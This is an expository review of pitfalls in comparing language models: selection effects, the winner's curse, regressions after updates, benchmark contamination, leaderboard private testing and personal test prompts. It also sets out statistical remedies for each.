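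These are real differences between the models, but they are not evidence that the preview is more capable. Suppose a user asks which of three phone contracts is cheapest. One model answers in a sentence and the other in a table, but both name the right contract. If the table contained a wrong price, the model that wrote it would have done worse. A user could also get tables from the stable version by asking for them, but asking a model to solve an equation does not help if the equation is too hard for it. The judge in this study was told to ignore factual correctness unless the description itself concerned it, so its verdicts could not show which version answered better.

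Differences in style can still mislead a judge of ability. Suppose a judge has learned from older models that long derivations tend to come with strong results. If a developer then trains its next model to explain more, the judge will predict higher ability even if the model solves no new problems. An evaluator can check for this by asking both models for the same format and length and judging the pairs again.

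The most common differences are also not always the most important. Kempf and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a copy tuned on risky financial advice. The copy's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496, and the description of this change had a frequency of 83%. The description of its harmful advice had perfect accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%. In another test, model diffing did not detect that a copy of Google's Gemma had been tuned to assume that the user is a woman, because the assumption hardly ever affected the answers to these prompts.

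Diffing did find that the tuned Gemma model made up facts more often, a difference that is relevant to ability. This description was only 72% accurate, so it is only a hypothesis. An evaluator could test it by giving both models factual questions with known answers, and some of those questions might be discriminating prompts.

Some diffing tools compare the models' internal workings instead of their outputs, which requires access to the models' parameters. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes one that found, in open-weight models, features linked to political censorship and to refusing requests for copyrighted text. These are also differences in behaviour, not ability.

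### Why evaluators still need harder items

A judge can rank models without harder items, but then nothing shows whether the ranking is right. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare the answers of eight models on each of four nearly saturated benchmarks. It runs a knockout tournament between the answers to each task and adds more detailed criteria in later rounds. Its rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from comparing every pair of answers, and on one benchmark the tournament cost a third as much.

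But the same judge made both sets of comparisons, so the agreement shows that the tournament is a good substitute for the full set, not that the judge recognizes ability. On GSM8K, the ranking by correct answers had a correlation of −0.57 with the judge's full ranking. The models were almost tied on correct answers, so their order in the first ranking may have been mostly noise. The judge may also have rewarded clear writing, which was one of its criteria. Results on harder mathematics problems could help decide between these explanations.

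Pairwise judging, as Hamada and colleagues use it, depends on harder items. Calculating k requires the reference models' abilities, which come from items that at least one strong model failed. An evaluator who has such items can usually give them to the new model directly, so comparing correct answers cannot replace discriminating prompts.

Comparing transcripts from easy tasks can reduce how often an evaluator has to run hard tests. Only the reference models need to take the hard test, which helps if each attempt is expensive to run or grade. The easy tasks can come from another subject. Transcripts from cybersecurity tasks predicted coding ability with an error of 0.35, compared with 2.14 for the baseline, although mathematics transcripts did not help. Judging the transcripts cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models.

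The reference results also go out of date. In science, the error for the early 2026 models was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023, so evaluators have to keep testing recent models on hard items. They also need to test the new models on some hard items, at least as a spot check. Hamada and colleagues needed harder mathematics problems to see that the judge had underrated the reasoning models of early 2025.

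## Why selected prompts exaggerate the difference between models

An evaluator who runs two models on a pool of hard prompts will naturally keep the ones that the newer model solved and the older one failed. On those prompts, the newer model scored 100% and the older one 0%. If both models try them again, the gap almost always shrinks, because luck produced some of the first results. This is regression to the mean, in which results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time.

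### Coin flips among the apparent wins

An imaginary pool contains 1,000 prompts. Both models always solve 750 of them. Another 200 are coin flips, which each model solves half the time. The last 50 are discriminating prompts, which the newer model solves 90% of the time and the older one 10%. The last two columns of the table show how many prompts an evaluator can expect to select by keeping those that the newer model solves and the older one fails, first in one run of each model, then in all three of three runs.

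| Kind of prompt | Number | Newer model solves | Older model solves | Selected, one run | Selected, three of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 750 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 200 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 3.1 |
| Discriminating | 50 | 90% | 10% | 40.5 | 26.6 |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 89.5% | 85.5% | 90.5 | 29.7 |

One run selects about 90 prompts, of which only 45% are discriminating. On a rerun of those 90, the newer model would solve 68% and the older one 32%, so the gap would fall from 100 points to 36. Across the whole pool, the gap is 4 points.

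Requiring the newer model to succeed in all three runs and the older one to fail in all three leaves about 30 prompts, 89% of them discriminating. But this rule loses nearly half of the 50 discriminating prompts, because even a model that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds three times in a row only 73% of the time. A majority rule, under which the newer model must succeed at least twice in three runs and the older one at most once, keeps 47 of the 50, but it also lets in 50 coin flips, as many as a single run does.

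Selecting prompts in two stages works better. The evaluator runs each model once on the whole pool, then ten more times on the 90 selected prompts, and keeps those that the newer model solves at least eight times and the older one at most twice. This leaves about 35 prompts that distinguish the models and almost none that were selected by chance. The two stages require about 3,800 answers, compared with 2,000 for the first stage alone.

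If both models had a 50% chance of passing each of the 250 harder prompts, one run would still produce about 62 apparent wins for the newer model, where it passed and the older model failed. Real models' results also vary between runs. In *Phantom Gains*, an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B answered 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero. The second time, it solved six problems that it had failed before and failed nine that it had solved.

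### How much measured gaps shrink

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, measured how much selection exaggerates differences on SkillsBench. This benchmark tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions that an agent can load. It compares two conditions instead of two models, but selection has the same effect. Each combination of agent and task is a cell, with at most three runs per condition. Zhang and Long set aside one run per condition, selected cells using the other runs, and checked the difference between conditions in the runs they had set aside. They averaged the results over 2,000 random splits.

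| Cells selected for | Effect of skills, selecting runs | Effect of skills, held-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| An apparent loss with skills | −56.2 points | −9.9 points |
| A score of at least 80% without skills | −16.1 points | −0.5 points |

The apparent losses were mostly luck, but some loss remained (95% interval −16.8 to −2.7 points). On the held-out runs, 26% of these cells showed a loss and 18% a gain. Zhang and Long caution against reading the ratio of 9.9 to 56.2 as the share of harm that was real, because the selected cells mix different kinds of effects.

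The selection in the second row used only the runs without skills. Selecting on the results of one condition is enough to create a false difference, because some cells scored 80% or more by luck. An evaluator who keeps every prompt that the older model fails creates a false difference in the same way. In the pool of 1,000, the older model fails about 145 prompts in one run and would solve 38% of those on a second try.

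Zhang and Long also tested a rule that chooses, for each cell, whichever condition scored better. On the recorded runs, this rule beat always loading the skills by 5.2 points. They then shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, and the rule still appeared to gain 9.7 points. On held-out runs, the rule scored 1.6 points lower than always loading the skills.

Gains also shrink when measured on new questions. *Regimes* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly modifies an AI system and keeps changes that raise its score on a test of long-term memory. In two early runs, the score rose by 18 and 8 points on the questions used to choose the changes, but by only 4 and 3 points on held-out questions. The two runs shared one held-out set, so their results are not independent.

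### The winner's curse

Selection also exaggerates the difference between models when an evaluator measures several options and reports the best one, such as the topic with the largest gain, the most favorable instructions or the best of several runs. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average exaggeration when the measurement errors are random and independent:

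exaggeration = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. κ (kappa) is the expected largest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two options, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Suppose an evaluator sorts prompts into 20 topics, the measured gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, and half of their variance is noise. The largest measured gain will then overstate that topic's real gain by about 0.5 × 5 × 1.87 = 4.7 points.

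The exaggeration can be worse if the evaluator reports only improvements. Suppose an update really lowers a score by 2 points and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The update will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and the measured gain in those cases will average about 1 point.

Standard confidence intervals also fail when options are nearly tied, because they don't account for the fact that a tiny change in the scores can change the winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice among several sets of instructions for one model. In simulations of near ties, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time when the rule always picked the top scorer. With a smoother rule, which gives every option some weight, they did so 93.7% to 96.0% of the time. The exaggeration also grew with the number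 of options searched.

In experiments with 11 small models on mathematics and law questions, the winning instruction scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. Luck explains only part of this gap. The reference is a weighted average of all the shortlisted instructions, with nearly equal weights (48% and 52% for two instructions scoring 30% and 40%), and the best instructions may really be better than that average. When Zhang and colleagues chose the winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, over ten random splits, its score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than with the usual method. This drop is a better guide to the effect of luck, although choosing from half the questions also makes the choice slightly worse.

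The winner's curse also inflates the scores of the best models on a public leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 173 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To test their method of correcting scores, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and scored them on the other half. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before correction and 0.7 afterwards.

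Choosing among repeated runs also exaggerates the difference between models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites measurements from 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. An evaluator who compares the best of several new runs with one old run could report a gain of a few points even if the models were identical.

### Searching in one direction

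An evaluator who looks only for prompts that the newer model alone solves will miss those that the older model alone solves. In the pool of 1,000, there are about 50 of the latter in the first run. Each model has about an even chance of solving nearly all of these, so on a rerun each would solve about half. On the 90 prompts that only the newer model solved, its lead shrinks on a rerun but is still 36 points. The evaluator has to collect and rerun both groups to see that the newer model's advantage is partly real and the older model's wins are nearly all luck.

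Searching only for prompts that favor one model can make it look better than an equally good model. On a set of expert-written software engineering tasks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra statistically tied on average. But their scores on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42, and on 14 tasks they differed by 40 points or more. Because the averages are so close, one model's large wins must be offset by the other's wins elsewhere, so an evaluator could find many examples that favor either model.

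Published examples often all favor the same model. The appendix of *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) presents seven questions that Claude Fable 5 answered correctly and three other models did not. These examples illustrate the model's reasoning, but they would mislead someone who read only the appendix. GPT-5 had higher raw scores on several benchmarks because Fable 5 refused to answer many questions. Fable 5 was usually more accurate on the questions it did answer.

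Software companies often have the opposite problem. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a search application whose developers had adjusted its prompts until an early version of GPT-4 passed every test. GPT-4.1 then passed 98% of the tests, and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Because the old model already had a perfect score, the tests could detect losses but not gains.

### Tasks that updated models newly fail

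The older model's wins are sometimes real. Sheng and Lu compared older and newer models from the same family on MBPP, a set of 500 short programming problems. In each of the five updates they studied, the newer model failed 17 to 40 problems that the older model had solved. They call these failures negative flips, and define the negative flip rate as their share of the older model's correct answers.

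Some negative flips are probably questions that the older model had barely got right. In random pairs of one flipped and one unflipped MMLU-Pro question, the older model was less confident about the flipped one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so low confidence does not explain the flips there.

Cacioli's repeated runs of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 show how selecting questions can make an update look far worse than it is. He excluded questions that both models always solved or always failed. Of the rest, Llama 3 had solved 187 at least 80% of the time. Llama 3.1 did reliably worse on 105 of these and reliably better on none. Of the 454 that Llama 3 had solved at most 20% of the time, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. Llama 3's success rates were already near 100% in the first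 group and near zero in the second, so Llama 3.1's rates could differ much in only one direction.

The results by subject are harder to attribute to luck. Llama 3.1 declined in physics and improved in economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 declined in law and improved in the other three. Cacioli points out that regression to the mean should affect every subject the same way.

Training can also raise a model's average score while making it worse on many problems. One self-trained model in *Phantom Gains* gained 5.6 points on 1,163 mathematics problems but lost the ability to solve 106 that it could solve before. An untrained model measured the same number of times lost a median of eight. The researchers had chosen problems near the limit of the model's ability, where such losses are easiest to detect, so 106 in 1,163 is not the rate to expect on ordinary problems.

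Other studies have found losses across whole groups of tasks:

- **Factual knowledge:** *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-nano answered 59.0% of the questions at one level of difficulty correctly, compared with 75.4% for the earlier GPT-5-nano.
- **Research and engineering:** *AutoLab* (2026) compared four pairs of old and new models on 36 tasks. Three of the new models improved, but Qwen 3.6 Plus did worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus. MiMo v2.5 Pro improved overall but lost ground on programming graphics chips. Each category has few tasks, so luck could explain some of the changes within categories.
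- **Judging search results:** Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade how relevant a passage was to a query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it got 5.7% of the older version's correct judgments wrong.

Grading instructions can determine whether a model update counts as a loss. With one set of instructions, Yu and colleagues found that exact agreement with humans fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 Mini. With another set, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. They repeated the Gemini Flash tests three times, and the overall scores hardly varied between runs, so luck is unlikely to explain changes in those averages. Individual judgments could still have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out.

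### Selecting on one run and measuring on another

An evaluator can avoid most of these errors by separating selection from measurement:

1. Fix the pool of prompts, the grading method and the selection rule before running either model, and give both models the same tools and settings.
2. Run both models on the whole pool and select prompts by the rule.
3. Run both models again on the selected prompts, and calculate the gap from the new runs alone.
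4. Apply the same rule in the other direction, and rerun the older model's wins too.
5. Report the number of prompts searched, the number selected in each direction, and any other models, topics or rules tried.

For the pool of 1,000 prompts, the report would state that the newer model alone solved 90 and the older model alone solved 50. On fresh runs, the newer model solved 68% of those 90 and the older model solved 32%, while each solved about half of the other 50. A reader could calculate the overall gain of 4 percentage points from the pool size and the two counts, as (90 − 50) / 1,000. McNemar's test on the same two counts gives a statistic of about 11, which is highly significant. Applying the test only to the 90 selected prompts would be meaningless, because the selection rule guarantees a split of 90 to 0.

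In *Phantom Gains*, untrained Qwen3-8B attempted 60 competition problems 128 times each and never solved 25 of them. In another 128 attempts at each problem, the same model solved seven of those 25, each exactly once. If the model had been trained between the two rounds, it would have seemed to learn to solve seven new problems. Requiring two successes to count a problem as newly solved removed all seven, but across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of the initially unsolved problems still met this stricter rule.

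The researchers therefore pooled 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. They compared new models with this baseline on each problem, correcting for the number of tests. As a check, they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as a new model. The test detected no improvement in any of the 11 cases. It did detect improvement on 36 of the 60 problems after the model was trained on a stronger model's answers.

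Running the models again on the selected prompts shows whether those prompts separate them, but a broader claim has to be tested on new prompts. For example, if most of the selected prompts are about geometry, the evaluator may suspect that the newer model is better at geometry, but has to test this on geometry problems that weren't used in the selection. Repeated runs also don't correct for a wrong answer key, because the grader will make the same mistake again.

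An evaluator can't count repeated runs as additional prompts. Kübler and colleagues point out that if every rerun gives the same results, counting each one separately can make the p-value as small as one likes. For example, five identical runs with a 35 to 15 split would give 175 to 75 and raise McNemar's statistic from 8 to 40, with no new evidence. It is better to average the runs for each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit of analysis.

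To estimate overall scores on programming tests, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends starting with two or three runs per problem, checking whether more would help, and spending the rest of the budget on more problems. Claims about single tasks need more runs. Zhang and Long estimate that even with 18 agents per task, three runs per condition can reliably detect only losses of more than about 24 points. Ten runs lower that threshold to about 13 points.

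### What a hand-picked example can establish

A single prompt can show that two models differ on it, provided that the evaluator has repeated the runs and checked the answer key. If the newer model solves a prompt in ten of ten runs and the older one in none of ten, luck is not a plausible explanation, because a coin-flip prompt would produce that result only about once in a million times. Even a search of 1,000 such prompts would be very unlikely to find one. Three successes against three failures are much weaker evidence, since about three of the 200 coin-flip prompts in the imaginary pool would produce that result.

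A single prompt on which the updated model does worse is enough to refute the claim that an update never makes anything worse, but not to establish how common the difference is. Suppose two evaluators each publish five prompts that only the newer model solves. One found them by searching 20 prompts and the other by searching 5,000, so such prompts made up 25% of the first search and 0.1% of the second, but the published examples could look alike.

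The arithmetic problem about the teacher's weekly pay, which Qwen2.5 solved and Qwen3 failed, is an example that Sheng and Lu say they selected after the fact. It illustrates a negative flip, but their counts over whole benchmarks are the evidence for how often flips occur.

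## What happens when the same chosen prompts are reused

A prompt that separates two models this year may fail to separate their successors, even if the evaluator checked its answer key and reran both models. A set of prompts can become less useful in four ways. The answers can enter the models' training data, which is called contamination. Developers can tune a model to the test, or to tests of that type. Evaluators can drop prompts that no longer rank the models in the order they expect. Or the models can improve until they all solve every prompt.

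### Telling the four causes apart

Each cause affects scores differently. The table shows how a newer model's score should compare with an older one's if only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Original prompts | New prompts of the same type | Other tests of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | Higher | Little change | Little change |
| Tuning to the type of test | Higher | Higher | Little change |
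| Dropping unwelcome prompts | Higher only if the dropped prompts don't count | Little change | Little change |
| A more capable model | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Contamination can make a prompt seem better at telling models apart than it is. If only the newer model was trained on the answer, repeated runs will keep showing a difference that comes from memorization.

Evaluators can skew a comparison without meaning to when they delete prompts. In the imaginary test of 500 prompts, an evaluator might assume that the 15 prompts only the older model solved are faulty, and delete them. The newer model's lead would grow from 4 points to about 7, although neither model had changed. To notice this, a reader needs the original list of prompts and the reason for each deletion.

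A model's output sometimes shows that it has memorised a test. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly because of contamination and the faulty tests. For some tasks, every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description. According to The Decoder, these models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but reproducing a few fixes doesn't show how much memorisation raised a model's score.

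### Writing a matched set of new questions

To measure those points, an evaluator needs new questions that are as hard as the old ones. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, wrote such a set for part of TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. They called it a retro-holdout, because they created it after the original was already public. People wrote all the new questions without help from language models, and the set had to pass four tests:

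- **Difficulty:** Three models trained before TruthfulQA came out had to score about the same on both sets.
- **Meaning:** An embedding model compared the questions, and the new ones had to be about as similar to each other as a random mixture of old and new ones would be.
- **Recognition by a model:** A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%.
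- **Recognition by people:** Volunteers saw two old questions and one new one and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, where chance is 33.3%.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models, and some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 dropped by 13.1 points, GPT-4 by 11.1 and Mistral 7B by 8.5. In an earlier study of the same three models, Mistral 7B was the best at reproducing hidden parts of TruthfulQA questions. A model's ability to reproduce test questions may therefore be a poor guide to how much its score is inflated, though three models are too few to be sure.

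Harder questions could still explain part of each gap. The three older models' scores on the two sets differed by only 1.2 to 3.3 points, but two of those differences had margins of error of 7 to 8 points. These models were also much weaker than GPT-4, so their scores couldn't establish whether the two sets were equally hard for a strong model.

Haimes and colleagues could not write matching questions for all of TruthfulQA. Its creators had selected some of the questions because a version of GPT-3 failed them, so matching questions would have had to go through the same filter. Because that version was no longer available, the team matched only the questions written without the filter. Evaluators who use adversarial filtering today will have the same problem if a developer withdraws their filter model. They can avoid it by using a filter model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

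### New versions of old problems for recent models

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a comparable test on 16 newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 turned each existing problem into a template with blanks, a program that fills the blanks with valid values, and a program that computes the answer, so new questions didn't have to be written by hand. The answer program had to give the original answer when run on the original values.

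They applied this method to GSM8K and to two years of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. They also used Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as AIME's but much less widely used. The table gives the average accuracy of the 16 models.

| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 points |
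| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 points |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 points |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 points |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of both AIME sets. The drop was about twice as large for the 2024 problems, which had been public for a year longer. It was also about twice as large when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions. Scores on Beyond-AIME hardly changed, so the rewriting process does not make every hard problem harder. The models probably did worse because they had become familiar with the original AIME problems.

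Some doubt remains, because a drop of 14 points on 30 problems is about four problems. The original numbers in a competition problem may allow a shortcut that new numbers remove. If that happened in several problems, all 16 models would do worse together. Cheng and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from the differences between models, so the intervals don't cover this risk. They have proposed but not yet run a better test, which uses problems published after every model's training ended. Those problems should show no drop.

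GSM8K has been public longer and is more widely used than the other benchmarks, yet the models solved its problems just as well with new numbers. It therefore seems to have stopped telling models apart because they improved at school arithmetic, or because developers trained them on many similar problems, not because they memorised the answers. But the new versions keep the original solution method, so a model that had memorised the method would still do well on them. This kind of test can therefore miss some contamination.

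Familiarity with reused prompts can also change how models rank against each other. On the new versions of AIME 2024, GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average loss. An evaluator who used only the original problems would have overestimated both models relative to the others.

### FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could and could not see

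Epoch AI could look for the same effect without writing new questions, because OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to only part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but no access to the other 20. The table gives GPT-5.4 Pro's results, with the number of solved problems calculated from the percentages.

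| Tiers | Shared with OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 52% (123 of 237) | 42% (22 of 53) |
| 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |

The model did better on the shared material in Tiers 1–3 and worse in Tier 4, but Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the true effect of access could be zero or larger than the gain from most model updates. The comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect were at least 21 points in Tiers 1–3 or about 40 points in Tier 4. To detect a 5-point effect as reliably, Epoch AI would need about 1,600 problems in each group.

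The Tier 4 difference is borderline. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, while a less conservative test gives about 0.03. But contamination would produce a difference in the opposite direction, so the held-out problems may just be easier. Earlier results from GPT-5 Pro show the same pattern. Epoch AI reported that five of the eight problems it had solved at least once were among the 20 held-out ones, so only three were among the 28 shared ones.

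Testing a model from another company, whose developer had seen none of the problems, could help settle this. If that model also does better on the held-out part, that part is probably easier. With 20 problems, though, the answer would still be imprecise.

In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all the problems and every solution except those to the held-out problems. If seeing the problems helped OpenAI, for example by letting it practise on similar ones, scores on both the held-out problems and the rest would rise, and the comparison would not show the advantage. The comparison also predates Epoch AI's June 2026 corrections.

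Readers also need to know who has access to the prompts. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its agreement required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. When Epoch AI announced the partnership, it did not at first explain what OpenAI could see.

### Private tests in Chatbot Arena

Users of Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, so developers cannot memorise a fixed answer key, but they can still tune their models to the kinds of prompts users write and the kinds of answers users prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these votes. It also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, the following month.

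"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much a developer could gain from Arena data by training three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena site, the copies beat Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on 70% Arena data therefore doubled the win rate on prompts from the same source without improving general knowledge. Arena, the organisation that runs the site, objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would respond.

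Singh and colleagues mainly criticized private testing. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants of its models on the site before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. A company can release the variant with the highest score and withdraw the rest, so the winning score may be partly luck (the winner's curse). Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

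The Leaderboard Illusion reports a test in which the same model was submitted to Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits. The intervals were about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

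Arena put the benefit at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that it shrinks as new votes come in. It also rejected a simulation in the paper that showed much larger gains, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would differ. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Arena runs the site and several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

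New votes correct for lucky scores, but not for tuning a model to voters' preferences. If a company learns from 27 tests that voters prefer long, cheerful answers and releases a model that writes them, the model keeps its higher score. Arena sees helping companies find their best models as a benefit of testing. But in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to suit human preferences.

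Arena has since adopted some of the paper's recommendations. By September 2025, it marked the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after its release (LMArena, 2025). It also promised to publish a list of retired models. Under its April 2026 policy (Arena, 2026), public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, whereas higher-scoring models used to appear more often. Companies can still test several variants in private, with no fixed limit, and Arena does not publish the scores of those they withdraw.

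### Personal test prompts

Many people have favourite prompts that they try on every new model. In 2025, someone on the forum Hacker News asked readers to share prompts that stump every model. Developers can easily find a prompt once it is posted, and it can enter the training data along with any correct answer in the replies. People who want to keep using their prompts therefore have a good reason not to post them.

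The best-known personal prompt is Willison's "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", which is public and which he gives to each new model. An SVG is an image written as code, so a model that produces only text can draw one. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he argued that a company that trained for this prompt would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles and see that those drawings looked worse.

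Willison had to do this in April 2026, when a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 small enough for his laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus* (2026), he describes trying one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle, and Qwen won again. He concluded that Alibaba had probably not cheated, but he very much doubted that Qwen was the more useful model. Both prompts test the same narrow skill, so the second could not correct for the first. The flamingo prompt is also no longer secret, because he published it.

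But another commenter, Topfi, reported on Hacker News that the same Qwen model's drawing of a sloth on a skateboard was barely recognisable. Each writer had only one image per prompt, so either result could have been unusual.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested the suspicion more carefully. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the 1,008 images on a five-point scale. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48. Pelicans and bicycles may both be hard to draw, so he also compared each model's score for the pelican on a bicycle with the score its other pelicans and bicycles would predict. None of the seven models did significantly better than predicted.

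The experiment, which cost about $80, could miss a fair amount of tuning. Its margins of error were about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The adjusted figures also compare each model with the average of the seven, so they would not show an advantage that all the companies had trained for equally. The test also could not detect whether a company had trained its model to draw SVGs in general. In *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (2026), Willison says Google is the only company whose staff he knows have worked specifically on SVGs. Such training makes a model better at drawing, but its pelicans then reveal less about its other abilities.

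Secret prompts are also less secret than they seem, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to it. Singh and colleagues point this out for Arena prompts, and it is also true of prompts that users send directly. Willison ran Qwen on his own computer, so Alibaba did not receive his flamingo prompt, but Anthropic did. Even if a newer model wins on all five of somebody's secret prompts, the exact p-value is still 0.06.

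### What the remedies cost and what they miss

Held-out items make contamination less likely and let evaluators measure it. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the answer keys. Evaluators also need about 400 public and 400 private items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point inflation in scores. Haimes and colleagues propose regularly comparing scores on the public and private items, but acknowledge that this puts a heavy burden on benchmark maintainers.

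Held-out items don't stop developers from tuning to the type of question, or models from improving. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks seem to saturate about as fast as public ones. The answer to a secret question may also be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

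**Regular replacement** gives answers less time to spread. Competitions such as AIME supply free new problems every year, but 30 problems are too few to separate similar models. Results on a new set also can't be compared with earlier results unless the older models are tested on it too, and their developers may have withdrawn them by then. In a simulation of four models, Singh and colleagues gradually changed the mix of prompts and removed one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four models stayed. New prompts will also become less useful over time. Cheng and colleagues found signs of familiarity with the AIME 2025 problems in models that mostly came out within about a year of the competition.

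Generated variants are cheap once a program can compute the answers. Cheng and colleagues spent about $100 to convert all 1,319 GSM8K problems and about $11 for each AIME problem. Experts checked 220 of the resulting competition problems and found no errors. But the method works only for questions with computable answers, so it can't replace prompts that ask for a proof or a legal memo. Developers can also generate the same kind of variants for training.

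Deliberately harder variants take more work because experts have to check them. Experts accepted 75% of Cheng and colleagues' harder problems at first and 95% after repairs. On 14 problems from AIME 2024, the harder versions reduced average accuracy from 85% to 59% and widened the gap between the first and fourth models from 1.4 points to 11.5. On AMO-Bench, a much harder set of olympiad problems, the same process raised accuracy from 32% to 40%. One likely reason is that the process only keeps problems whose answers a program can compute and a model can check. It can therefore refresh an easy test, but it may not produce problems hard enough for the strongest models.

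**Retiring public prompts** prevents people from drawing conclusions from tests that reuse has made unreliable. Retiring them is easy, but it ends a series of comparable scores, and the evaluator still has to find new prompts. It also lets evaluators drop tests that produce unwelcome results. The Decoder noted that OpenAI might benefit from abandoning SWE-bench Verified if contamination made its rivals look better there, although OpenAI's evidence of faulty tests and memorised fixes was a good reason to stop using it. Evaluators can reduce this suspicion by deciding in advance when they will retire a test. Haimes and colleagues suggest retiring a benchmark once models score significantly higher on its public items than on its private ones.
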